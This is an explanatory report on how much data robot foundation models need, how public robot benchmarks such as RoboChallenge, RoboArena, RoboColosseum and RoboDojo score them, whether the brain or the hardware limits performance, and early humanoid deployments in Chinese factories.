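Xiaomi has published some of the clearest evidence that more hours of training data help. It trained versions of its 5-billion-parameter model on different amounts of gripper recordings, gave them all the same post-training, and tested them on real robots in rooms that were not in the training data. The tasks were putting away shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa.

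Without any gripper recordings, the robots succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts. The rate rose to 53 per cent with about 2,500 hours of recordings, 69 per cent with 10,000 hours and 75 per cent with 20,000 hours, so the last doubling added only six points. The success rate for putting away shoes rose from zero to 75 per cent.

Bigger models also did better. With 20,000 hours of training data, the success rate rose from 61 per cent for a model with 2.6 billion parameters to 75 per cent for one with 5 billion and 79 per cent for one with 10 billion.

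Xiaomi ran these comparisons only up to 20,000 hours of data, to save computing. The 100,000 hours in its headline are 2.3 doublings beyond that, and the experiment does not show what the extra data added. The robots had also practised all four tasks in post-training, so the test measures how well they do familiar tasks in new rooms with new objects, not whether they can do new tasks.

The finished model needed less extra training than its rivals to learn new jobs. Xiaomi gave it an average of nine hours of recordings for each of four unfamiliar tasks, including loading a washing machine and refilling a printer. It succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts, compared with 40 per cent for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. A customer would still have to record about nine hours of demonstrations for each job, and the robot would fail in a quarter of attempts.

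AgiBot's data give a longer curve. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the average score rose from 0.28 without pre-training to 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. They fitted the results with a power law:

*g* = 1.24 · *n*^(−0.08)

Here *n* is the number of demonstrations and *g* is the gap between the score and a perfect 1. The fit is very close, but the exponent is so small that a firm would need 2^(1/0.08), or nearly 6,000, times as many demonstrations to halve the gap. A curve fitted to the last three scores alone is steeper, and by that curve halving the gap would take about 1,000 times as many.

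Halving the gap that remains at a million demonstrations would raise the score to 0.79, about the level Yao has in mind. The Qwen Team counted about 2,400 hours in the part of AgiBot's collection recorded with grippers, so halving the gap would take very roughly 2 to 14 million hours. That is closer to Gao Jiyang's estimate than to Yao's. However, AgiBot's robots had demonstrations of the test tasks, while Yao is talking about the harder problem of working without them. A curve with four points is unreliable a thousand times beyond its last one, but it does make estimates in the millions of hours look reasonable.

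Whether more data seem to help also depends on the test. The Qwen Team trained its model on different shares of its collection, from 1 to 100 per cent. On simulated tasks that looked like the final training examples, more data made no clear difference. When the team changed the lighting, background and clutter, success rose steadily with the amount of data, reaching 56.6 per cent. But more data helped reliably only in the shared format, and gains were smaller and less consistent in less unified formats.

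*Beyond Data Scaling* puts more emphasis on how a model uses its data. Like Xiaomi's researchers, its authors wanted to stop robot training from damaging what a vision-language model has already learned, so they mixed in ordinary captioned pictures and froze the network's early layers. They also trained three different action modules on the same network at once, so that what the network learned would not suit only one of them.

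Their model succeeded in 49.5 per cent of attempts on a simulated humanoid absent from its earlier training, using a fifth of the available demonstrations. Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 reached 47.6 per cent using all of them. Their model needed only public data and 16 graphics processors. INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, reports an even larger reduction for its SPEAR-1 model, which needed about a twentieth as many robot demonstrations after learning to judge three-dimensional positions from other data.

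Better training methods can therefore greatly reduce how much data a firm needs to record, but volume still matters. Xiaomi's model, trained on over 100,000 hours of data, succeeded in 13.9 per cent of attempts on the simulated test RoboDojo, compared with 7.6 per cent for the model from *Beyond Data Scaling*. The two models differ in more than their data, so the extra hours may not explain the whole gap. Even with that much data, Xiaomi's model failed in about six out of seven attempts.

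## How robot brains are tested and what the scores mean

Xiaomi's model did far better in its developers' own tests than on RoboDojo. Both results can be accurate, because a success rate depends not only on the model but also on the robot, the tasks, the training beforehand and the person who arranges the objects. Three public tests on real robots try to control some of these factors in different ways. Spirit AI has come first in two of them.

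### Why results are hard to repeat

Testing a robot brain means running it on a real robot, and after every attempt somebody has to put the objects back and judge the result. At five minutes an attempt, 300 attempts take 25 hours of robot time. Researchers therefore often make only ten or so attempts per task, and the results can vary widely. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model's success rate on one task, with the same objects, can change from 0 to 100 per cent between rounds of testing.

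Part of the variation comes from the testers. Yakefu and colleagues had three kinds of tester run two tasks. People who had recorded the demonstrations tried to place the objects as they had before. Newcomers, who had read only the instructions, got less stable results. The models' own developers got the best results because they noticed where the robot tended to succeed and kept putting the objects in those "sweet spots", though the placements looked random. Many of the success rates that robot firms publish come from tests by their own staff, who have the same incentive to get high scores.

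Even a careful tester can't restore a scene exactly, since daylight changes and cameras shift. Yakefu and colleagues accept this variation because a useful robot should cope with it. When they altered or partly covered the camera images from one typical run, the models' movements barely changed. But this test covered only one scene, and the models that Zhou and colleagues tested did much worse in the changed scenes of LIBERO-Plus.

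A simulator can restore a scene perfectly, but a model may do well there without the ability the test is meant to measure. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that a score measures success in one fixed set-up, although researchers routinely treat it as evidence of general skill. To show that a model can take such shortcuts on the LIBERO benchmark, Jiang and colleagues used a network with only 90 million parameters and no language encoder, the part that would process the instructions.

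### RoboChallenge and Spirit v1.5

Dexmal, a Chinese robotics firm, launched RoboChallenge in October 2025 with Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. RoboChallenge's first set of tasks, Table30, has 30 jobs on or around a table, such as stacking bowls, plugging in a network cable and watering a plant. Ten robots of four types do these jobs, of which three types are single arms and the fourth has two arms.

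A team downloads up to 1,000 demonstrations of each task and trains its model on them. The model runs on the team's computers and controls the robots over the internet. Before each attempt, a tester sees an image from an earlier demonstration laid over the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match. The model gets ten attempts at each task, or 300 in total.

Each attempt is worth up to ten points. In the drawer task, the robot earns two points for reaching the drawer, three for turning its gripper towards the handle, four for pulling the drawer open and one for moving its arm back. The last step isn't essential, so a robot that stops with its hand on the open drawer still succeeds, with nine points. The robot loses half a point for each retry. A successful attempt can therefore have a low score if it took many retries, and a robot can still score highly if it fails only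 at the last essential step.

In the organisers' first round, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did best, with 61.84 points and a success rate of 42.67 per cent. Spirit v1.5 took first place in January 2026 with 66.09 points and a success rate of 50.33 per cent, Xinhua reported. Spirit v1.5 succeeded in 151 of 300 attempts, compared with 128 for π0.5. The difference of 23 successes is probably more than luck, but it is not large, and Spirit v1.5 still failed about half the time.

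Success rates in the first round varied widely by type of task. Across all five entries, they averaged 42 per cent for simply picking something up and putting it down, 8 per cent for tasks with soft materials, and 5 per cent for tasks in which the same image can appear at different stages. Models without a memory can hardly complete this last type.

RoboChallenge's organisers cannot check which model is controlling their robots, or whether a person is helping it. They rely on teams to be honest and encourage them to release their models. Spirit AI published its model and evaluation code so that others could check the result. The release included both the base model and a version with further training. The organisers also publish videos of the attempts, which PRM-as-a-Judge (2026) used to score the robots' partial progress again, with an AI model as the judge.

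### RoboArena and Spirit v1.6

RoboChallenge repeats the same scenes as exactly as possible. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) lets the testers choose the tasks instead. Its first network covered seven universities, all using the same kind of robot, a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper on a movable table.

A tester asks a central server for two models, and the server picks them at random without revealing their names. The tester arranges some objects, types an instruction and runs the first model, then restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the second. The tester then gives each model a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains why. Developers can't train their models for a particular task because they don't know what a tester will ask for.

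The server combines these comparisons into a ranking that accounts for task difficulty. To check the method, Atreya and colleagues collected 612 comparisons and had testers run the five remaining models on every task, which took 4,284 attempts. The ranking from the comparisons matched the full results better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did.

On 3 June 2026 Spirit AI announced that Spirit v1.6 had reached first place on RoboArena with a score of 1,924. Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy was second with 1,881 and its DreamZero third with 1,763, according to *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026). Nvidia, which helped develop RoboArena, had held first place with Cosmos3 for two days (The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*).

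Nvidia describes RoboArena's numbers as Elo scores, a scale that comes from chess. On that scale, a model with a lead of *d* points should win this share of its comparisons:

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Spirit v1.6's 43-point lead over Cosmos3 means it would be expected to win 56 per cent of their head-to-head comparisons, so the two models were close. Its 161-point lead over DreamZero means an expected win rate of 72 per cent. Neither percentage measures how often the robot finished its task, because a model that fails every time can still rank first if the others fail earlier.

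Spirit v1.6's position was also uncertain. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a blog post from June 2026, notes that RoboArena had started to mark models with few comparisons, and that Spirit was competing for first place "with low confidence". The mark refers to the amount of data, not to suspected cheating.

However, RoboArena had a problem with cheating that month. Karl Pertsch, one of its maintainers, wrote that they had seen evidence of manipulation and had taken steps to protect the test (Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*). According to the blog post, some teams that volunteered to compare models often did not finish the comparisons. This can distort a ranking if testers recognise a model and abandon the comparisons it is losing. Neither source names a team.

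Spirit AI's first places on RoboChallenge and RoboArena are both evidence that its models were among the best available at the time. The two results complement each other because teams can train for RoboChallenge's tasks but not for RoboArena's. However, all the robots were arms fixed to tables or movable platforms, so the rankings don't show how well the models control Spirit AI's own humanoids.

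### RoboColosseum, with and without practice

RoboColosseum is the only one of the three tests to include a humanoid, and it tests models both with and without training on its tasks. A laboratory at the National University of Singapore runs it with Hugging Face and two other organisations. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the first results, from September and October 2026.

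The tests used a cheap single arm called the SO-101, a Franka arm, a pair of YAM arms and Unitree's G1. Five of the eight AI systems were VLAs, including two from China, Galaxea's G0.5 and Robbyant's LingBot-VLA 2.0. The other three were the general AI models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The tests did not include Spirit AI's models.

In the part of the test that allowed practice, the team chose five tasks for each robot and recorded 100 demonstrations of each task, on the same robot and in the same place as the test. The team trained each VLA on these demonstrations, then gave it 25 attempts at each task. The table shows the average success rates.

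| Model | SO-101 | Franka | Two YAM arms | Unitree G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 (Nvidia) | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 (Allen Institute for AI) | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 (Galaxea) | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 (Robbyant) | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

The humanoid's tasks included carrying a box, folding a towel and loading a washing machine. Research groups have taught the same type of robot to dance and climb, but no model completed any of these tasks, and average progress was between 13 and 23 per cent.

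In the part without practice, paid testers chose tasks at 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts and factories. As in RoboArena, they ran two unnamed models one after the other, making 5,699 comparisons in all. They also rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The ranking method uses both models' results, so if both fail, it treats the task as harder instead of just recording a tie.

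Nguyen and colleagues sorted these tasks into six categories, such as stacking, opening and closing, and handling soft materials. No system succeeded in more than 13 per cent of attempts in any category. MolmoAct2 was the best VLA in all six. Its expected win rate against an average system was 58 to 77 per cent, counting a tie as half a win, but it finished the task in only 6 to 13 per cent of its attempts.

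The best result was 93.6 per cent with practice and at most 13 per cent without it. Lack of practice doesn't explain the whole gap, because the tasks were different and the testers chose many hard ones. On tasks they rated 9 or 10 for difficulty, the success rate without practice was 0.4 per cent. A fairer comparison uses only the tasks they rated 1 to 4, where the systems together succeeded in 30.7 per cent of attempts without practice, while the five VLAs averaged about 53 per cent with practice across the three arm set-ups.

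RoboChallenge found a similar drop. π0.5 succeeded in 42.67 per cent of attempts when the organisers trained a separate version for each task. Its success rate was 17.67 per cent when one version for each type of robot was trained on all the tasks, with about 50 demonstrations per task, although different people did that training.

A factory with one fixed job can record 100 demonstrations of it, so the result with practice is the useful one there. The result without practice matters more for a household robot, which will constantly meet tasks that nobody has demonstrated to it. A model's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on the other. On the Franka arm, π0.5 was the worst of the five VLAs without practice and the best with it. Across the three arm set-ups, only 13 of 30 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings, about as many as would be expected by chance.

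General AI models also did surprisingly well without practice. They made more progress than VLAs in 394 of 901 comparisons and less in 265. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating on the Franka arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest on the other two arm set-ups. Grok 4.7 did worse than the VLAs it was compared with.

### Who leads now?

By December 2026, which robot brain ranked highest depended on the test. In September, Simate came first on RoboDojo (Gasgoo, *GenRobot Helps Simate Top the RoboDojo Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Leaderboard*, 2026). In October, GPT-6 Astra led a ranking by the Chinese evaluation group SuperCLUE, and models from Alibaba and ZTE tied for best among Chinese models (ifeng, *具身大脑榜单出炉*, 2026). In early December, a company with links to Tsinghua University reported the best public score, 75.7 per cent, on LADDER-Lite, a test of long tasks (齐, *75.7%！清华系具身大脑公司拿下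 LADDER-Lite 最高公开成绩*, 2026).

These results can't be compared directly, because a score of 75.7 per cent on one test may be less impressive than 50 per cent on a harder one. Some rankings leave out important competitors. For example, Spirit AI had no entry in June on RoboLab, Nvidia's simulated test, where Cosmos3-Nano-Policy was first. Nvidia's staff run all the evaluations for that test. With so many rankings, several firms can truthfully claim first place at the same time.

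### Nine successes in ten attempts

Suppose a robot succeeds in nine out of ten attempts. Its success rate in the test is 90 per cent, but its true rate, the one it would show over thousands of attempts under the same conditions, could be quite different. The Wilson interval, which Nguyen and colleagues also use, gives a range of plausible values:

[ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* · √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

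Here *p* is the share of successes, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 10, the result is 0.789 ± 0.193, or roughly 60 to 98 per cent. A robot with a true success rate of 60 per cent would still score nine or ten out of ten in about one test in 22.

| Successes | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79–96% |
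| 90 of 100 | 83–94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88–92% |

Each VLA failed all 125 of its attempts on the G1. By the same formula, its true average success rate on those tasks could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

These ranges account only for chance, and they assume independent attempts under typical conditions. If the cup were in the same easy position for 1,000 attempts, the result would be a precise success rate for that position only. Rankings also need a lot of data. Nguyen and colleagues needed about 1,100 comparisons to put 90 per cent of the pairs of systems in the same order as in their full results, and almost 4,800 to reach 95 per cent.

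### Spirit AI's 90 per cent

Spirit AI's success rate of 90 per cent for simple tasks in structured living rooms comes from Reuters' interview with Gao Yang, not from one of these public tests. If a robot did 20 such tasks a day, it would fail twice a day at 90 per cent. At 60 per cent it would fail eight times a day, and at 98 per cent about three times a week. Interpreting the figure requires answers to several questions:

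- How many attempts did the robots make, and does the figure include all of them?
- What were the tasks? Putting a cup on a table is much easier than folding a blanket.
- Had the robots trained on those tasks, with the same objects or in the same rooms?
- What counted as success? In RoboColosseum's laptop task, MolmoAct2 nearly closed the lid in 24 of 25 attempts but closed it completely in only seven. Its success rate could be 96 or 28 per cent, depending on the definition.
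- Who arranged the rooms and judged the results?
- How much time and how many retries did the robots get, and did a person ever help?

Whether Spirit AI's robots had trained on the tasks probably matters most. Yakefu and colleagues found that strong models such as π0.5 could reach 90 per cent on RoboChallenge's simple picking tasks after training on them, so Spirit AI's figure is quite believable for tasks its robots had practised. For unpractised tasks, it would be about three times the 30.7 per cent that RoboColosseum's systems achieved on easier tasks, and a much bigger achievement than either of the company's first places.

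## Whether the brain really is the weakest part

A low success rate doesn't show which part of the robot failed. A robot may drop a cup because its brain chose a bad grip, or because its fingers are too weak to hold the cup. Gao Yang's claim that the brain is the weakest part needs a test that separates these two causes.

One such test is to have a skilled person operate the same robot remotely on the same tasks. The person takes over from the brain, while the arms, grippers and motors stay the same. Two differences in success rate, *S*, then divide up the robot's shortfall:

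brain gap = *S*(operator) − *S*(model)

body and link gap = *S*(bare hands) − *S*(operator)

The remote-control equipment that links the operator to the robot limits what the operator can see, feel and do. If a model succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts, an operator in 70 per cent and a person with bare hands in 100 per cent, the gap between the model and the operator is 30 percentage points, and so is the gap between the operator and the person with bare hands.

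### Ten models against skilled operators

RoboDojo, the test on which Xiaomi's newer model succeeded in 13.9 per cent of simulated attempts, also includes tasks for real robots. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these to compare ten models with human operators. There were 18 tasks, six for each of three types of two-armed robot. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of each task and trained one copy of each model per type of robot. Each model then had ten attempts at each task, or 180 in all. Three people who didn't know which model they were watching scored every video, giving partial credit for completed steps.

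Each operator had more than 1,500 hours of experience with real robots. The operators moved a second pair of arms of the same type, and the robot's arms copied their movements. The table shows the results as of 3 July 2026.

| | ARX X5 | Piper | Piper X | Success, all tasks | Score, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| π0.5 | 13.3% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 12.8% | 22.9 |
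| InternVLA-A1 | 3.3% | 18.3% | 0% | 7.2% | 12.0 |
| GalaxeaVLA (G0) | 0% | 13.3% | 0% | 4.4% | 9.0 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 8.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 3.9% | 7.9 |
| X-VLA | 1.7% | 8.3% | 0% | 3.3% | 7.6 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 0% | 1.7% | 5.9 |
| π0 | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 1.7% | 5.8 |
| StarVLA-α | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 1.7% | 4.1 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0.6% | 1.6 |
| DM0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

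The operators never failed, while the best model, π0.5, succeeded in 23 of 180 attempts, a brain gap of 87 percentage points. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 in three full rounds, and its overall success rate had a standard deviation of only one point. Lack of time doesn't explain the gap, because the limit for each task was one and a half times the length of a slow demonstration.

π0.5 did much better on some types of task than on others. The operators had perfect results on all of them.

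| Type of task | Number of tasks | π0.5's success | π0.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking bowls or standing a bottle upright | 2 | 55% | 72.0 |
| Gathering or sorting several objects | 5 | 12% | 25.3 |
| Other jobs with several steps, such as preparing food or sweeping up blocks | 6 | 8% | 14.1 |
| Fitting objects together or into holders | 5 | 2% | 11.6 |

In one of the fitting tasks, the robot had to plug a charger into a power strip and then connect the cable. The ten models made 100 attempts in total and earned no credit, even for partial steps. The operators succeeded every time, so the arms are accurate enough for the task.

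Many of the failures also looked like software problems. Several models made jittery movements or kept repeating actions that achieved nothing. In one simulated task, the robot had to pass a thick card from one hand to the other and push it into a slot. Many models failed to line up the card but still made the pushing movement.

Part of the gap depends on who trains the model. Spirit v1.5 succeeded only once in 180 attempts on RoboDojo, where Chen and colleagues trained it, although it had succeeded about half the time on RoboChallenge, where Spirit AI trained it. Spirit AI might have done better on RoboDojo too, but a customer who trained the model without the company's help could have the same trouble as Chen and colleagues.

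The operators were less successful in simulation. They completed 76 per cent of attempts across 42 tasks, compared with 8.8 per cent for Tencent's Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, the best of 30 models. They did worst on the eight tasks that required precision, completing 64 per cent of attempts. Much of their shortfall probably came from having to work through virtual-reality controllers. The simulated arms were probably not the cause, because a motion-planning program had used the same arms to produce the demonstrations for seven of the eight precision tasks.

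### What the operators' success leaves out

The operators were bound to be able to do RoboDojo's real tasks. They had helped to record the demonstrations, and a task the grippers couldn't do would never have produced 100 successful recordings. The perfect score shows that these robots can physically do these 18 tasks, but it is weak evidence about the many jobs that nobody would try with a gripper. The test doesn't yet include robots with human-like hands, touch sensors or legs, though Chen and colleagues plan to add them.

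Success rates also don't measure speed. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), people picked up a pen in about 7 seconds by hand but needed about 31 seconds with the best remote-control method. They succeeded in all 40 attempts both ways. The body and link gap is therefore zero by success rate, but the remote-controlled robot took more than four times as long.

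An operator can also make a robot's body look worse than it is. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a five-fingered hand on tasks such as turning a block with the fingers or moving a hammer into position and using it. When the robot hand simply copied the operator's finger movements, it turned the block in 27 per cent of attempts and never completed the hammer task.

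The team then trained a low-level controller by reinforcement learning in simulation. The operator's movements set targets for the robot's fingertips and the object's position, and the controller moves the fingers to reach them. Success rose to 80 per cent with the block and 67 per cent with the hammer, using the same hand. Under the simple formula, the earlier failures would have counted as failures of the body, although better motion control fixed most of them. However, the method relies on motion-capture equipment to track the object, which a robot in a kitchen wouldn't have.

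*SAPS* (2026) gives another reason not to treat a human operator's performance as the upper limit of what a robot can do. Thirteen people controlled a real robot both alone and with help from a vision-language-action (VLA) model. They succeeded significantly more often with help than alone under all three methods of combining the person and the model.

The method also doesn't test today's brains in a better body. Even if an operator proves that a gripper can pick up a parcel, a suction cup could still raise the model's success rate, because it only needs to touch a suitable patch of surface and the brain no longer has to find a place for each finger. Better hardware can therefore make up for a weak brain even when a human operator can do the task with the existing hardware.

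### Is touch the missing part?

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, thinks the industry is neglecting the hand. Fortune (2025) counts him among the most prominent sceptics of humanoids. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that companies were training robots on the wrong data. A video of somebody's hands shows how the fingers move, but not how hard they press or whether the object is starting to slip.

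Brooks writes that in machine learning's successes with speech, images and text, engineers first put the raw signal into a form that suited the task. Speech systems, for example, usually divide sound into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers developed to keep the parts a listener needs. Nobody has comparable techniques for recording touch, storing it and playing it back, and a larger network can't recover information that the recordings don't contain.

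A lot of information is missing. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

The match experiment is nearly the reverse of the remote-operation test, because the woman's brain and muscles stayed the same and only her fingertip sensation changed. It shows that a very good brain works much less well without touch. But she still lit the match, so sight and the feeling in the rest of her hand partly made up for the loss. She had also spent her life learning to use her hands with normal sensation, which no robot has done.

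Brooks has a commercial interest too, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who prefer humanoids. He expects profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

RoboDojo is evidence against the broadest form of his argument. Its demonstrations contain camera images and joint positions but no touch data, and the operators presumably worked mainly by sight. They still plugged in chargers, capped pens and inserted test tubes every time. Detailed touch seems unnecessary for jobs like these, at least when a human controls the robot.

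Touch can still improve the training data. For *The Missing Touch*, Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026) built a remote-controlled robot finger that moves in two directions. The operator always felt the overall force on the finger. A pad of 32 tiny inflatable domes could also reproduce the pattern of contact on the operator's fingertip.

Twelve people used the device to press one of two buttons a centimetre apart without looking. Without the fingertip pad, they often overshot and had to go back. With all 32 domes working separately, their movements were more consistent and closer to those they made with a bare finger.

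Kota and colleagues then trained π0.5 on demonstrations recorded with and without this feedback. The version trained with feedback succeeded more often and worked faster. In this case, a weakness in the link had become a weakness in the brain, because the model learned from the operators' clumsy movements. However, the rig was very simple, and it would be much harder to add such feedback to a whole hand handling loose objects.

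Researchers have also started to collect the touch data that Brooks says is missing. *TouchBridge* (2026) uses touch when converting recordings of human hands into robot demonstrations. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 72.5 per cent of attempts after training on 60 converted demonstrations per task, compared with 77.5 per cent after the same number of teleoperated ones. The human demonstrations were much faster to record. This suggests that touch data need not always come from slow work with real robots, but the comparison doesn't show how much the touch readings contributed.

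### The bottle cap and the last millimetre

Gao admits that fine movements such as unscrewing a bottle cap are still difficult, and the cause could be the hand as much as the brain. The fingers have to grip the cap firmly enough to turn it, let go, and grip it again without knocking the bottle over.

CogACT2 unscrewed a cap in about half its attempts, but only after broad training. Its hands were therefore good enough to do the job at least that often. The result doesn't show whether touch sensors, stronger fingers or more training would prevent the remaining failures.

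Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, told the World Robot Conference in August 2026 that robots' movements can go wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*). Hardware can cause errors of this size. If a shoulder joint is a tenth of a degree off, a hand 70 centimetres away misses its target by about 1.2 millimetres.

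A person corrects such an error by watching the plug approach the socket and moving it slightly. A robot brain could do the same using a camera on the robot's wrist. The remedy Wang proposes is also software. Unitree is developing a system in which an AI tests a robot's control code and scores the results, with people helping to improve it. Wang also said that robots were less efficient than human workers and needed retraining for every new task.

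Brain-first developers reply that intelligence has held back even robots with good hardware. Spirit AI's Han Fengtao came to this view while he was technology chief of an industrial robot maker, according to KrASIA, so it would be hard to accuse him of overlooking hardware. Gao points to how quickly robots have improved. He told Reuters, in the interview that AsiaOne published, that when Spirit AI started in 2024 a robot could do only one isolated task well, such as pouring water, but that robots now carry out long, complex jobs across large spaces. Robots' bodies also improved over that period, though, so his comparison separates the effects of hardware and intelligence less cleanly than RoboDojo does.

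RobotEra, by contrast, started with the hand. Chen Jianyu, a Tsinghua University academic, founded the Beijing company with Xi Yue in 2023. *China's Humanoid Robot Boom, Part II* (Lucia, 2026) reports that it develops five-fingered hands alongside its humanoids and has made logistics an early target. The approach makes sense if a firm expects good brains to become widely available, since every robot that uses one will need something to hold objects with. But five fingers give the brain more joints to control than a simple gripper does.

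### Wear and battery life

Remote operation can't show whether a robot would last a year in a factory. A full round of RoboDojo's real tasks takes only about three hours and 20 minutes, so a hand could pass every task and still break the following week.

Brooks writes that nobody has yet made jointed fingers with enough strength, robustness and lifetime for real industrial use. He says the two-jaw gripper remains the most common robot hand, and that one German company sells more than 1,000 varieties. He gives no measured lifetimes, and newer hands may last longer, but industrial use is demanding. A robot that closes its hand every ten seconds for 20 hours a day makes 7,200 grips daily and more than two million in 300 working days. If a cable in one finger wore out after 100,000 grips, somebody would have to replace it every two weeks.

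Batteries limit a robot in a similar way. If a robot could work for two hours and then had to charge for one, a customer would need three robots to do the work of two, unless somebody swapped the batteries. This could make the robots too expensive even if their brains never made a mistake. Fixed arms avoid the problem because they can run on mains power, so table-top tests are a poor guide to what a mobile humanoid can do in a day.

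### Which side is right about which tasks

Gao is right about most tasks that involve handling firm objects the robot can see clearly. Existing arms can put things in a basket, hang up mugs and plug in a charger, but the models in RoboDojo usually failed at these tasks. His case is even stronger for unfamiliar instructions, because changing the hand would not help a robot work out which object somebody meant. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks of this kind, the best model succeeded in 1.7 per cent of attempts and the operators in 80 per cent.

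Brooks has the better case for work that depends on feeling what the eyes can't see, such as picking up a match, finding a button without looking or noticing that a wet glass has started to slip. A better brain would help with these jobs, but it would need suitable sensors and recordings of touch to learn from. Turning a tool within the hand partly supports both positions. The hand Li and colleagues used could do it once the motion controller improved, but only with equipment that tracked the tool's exact position.

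For a simple job that never changes, the brain may no longer be the main problem. In *Teleopit* (2026), an operator controlling a humanoid put a bottle into a box in 96 of 100 attempts. GR00T N1.7, trained on those successful attempts, succeeded in 19 of 20, and a smaller model in 18. Twenty attempts are too few to establish the exact success rate, but a better brain could probably raise it only slightly. A factory that needed only this job done would gain more from a robot that worked faster, ran longer between charges and had more durable hands.

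## What the robots do at work

Chinese humanoid robots did some regular work in 2026, mostly in factories. They usually handled one or two steps of a longer job. Their reported success rates were far higher than in public tests, largely because a factory can set up a task nearly the same way every time. Most of the figures come from the robot's maker or its customer, and some of those customers have also invested in the maker.

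### Two robots at CATL

CATL, the world's largest maker of electric-car batteries, announced in December 2025 that Spirit AI's robots were working at its plant in Luoyang. Yicai's *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant* explains that somebody has to connect high-voltage plugs to test each battery pack before it leaves the line. The job is dangerous as well as repetitive, so a robot could be worth using even if it saved little labour.

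CATL calls the robots Xiao Mo. According to Gasgoo's *CATL brings humanoid robots onto battery lines in scale manufacturing*, the company says they connect the plugs successfully more than 99 per cent of the time and about as fast as an experienced worker. CATL also says they handle nearly three times a worker's daily load, which VnExpress' *World's largest EV battery maker CATL rolls out humanoid robots* attributes to their running around the clock. A robot working at a worker's speed for three eight-hour shifts would do three times as much as a worker does in one.

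CATL's founder backs Spirit AI, so the company isn't a neutral judge. Caixin's *CATL Tests Humanoid Robots on Battery Production Lines* (2025), published the same week, described the project as a test and a cautious step into industrial robotics.

Reports of how many robots Spirit AI has at work differ by about a factor of ten. Reuters reported tens of Moz1 robots at CATL and the retailer JD.com, in the interview AsiaOne published in September 2026. Spirit AI's Han Fengtao told Bloomberg that several hundred units were deployed in China, according to AInauten's short summary of the Bloomberg interview, *China's Spirit AI bets on smarter robot brains*. Both figures could be right if Han was counting every customer and every kind of site, since he also mentioned robots that deliver paper and shred documents in offices. For robots doing industrial or warehouse work, "tens" is the safer figure.

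CATL uses another company's robot, the Galbot S1, at its Ningde base. The S1 has wheels and two arms that can carry 50 kilograms, and it moves and sorts materials for battery assembly. It passed CATL's acceptance test in March 2026 and then worked day and night for more than three months, according to Gasgoo's *XiaoZhi Weekly News* (2026). Its battery lasts eight hours, so working day and night must have involved charging breaks, battery swaps or several robots taking turns. Gasgoo doesn't give the number of robots or a success rate. Galbot and CATL were still working on harder jobs, including fastening screws and assembling wire harnesses.

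Factories have plenty of conventional robot arms, but adapting them is expensive. Cang Yu, who runs Galbot's industrial business, said that even battery packs of the same specification can have labels in different places for different carmakers. Refitting a line can take so long that the next model arrives before the factory has recovered the cost, he said in Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026). A robot that could adapt by itself would avoid the refit.

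### Xiaomi's nut-fitting station

Xiaomi has published more about its robots' factory work than most firms. In its car plant, a humanoid takes self-tapping nuts from a feeder and places them in a fixture, and the station then tightens them automatically. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), this is difficult because the grooves inside the nut have to line up, the robot's grip varies slightly each time, and a magnetic positioning pin can pull the nut out of place.

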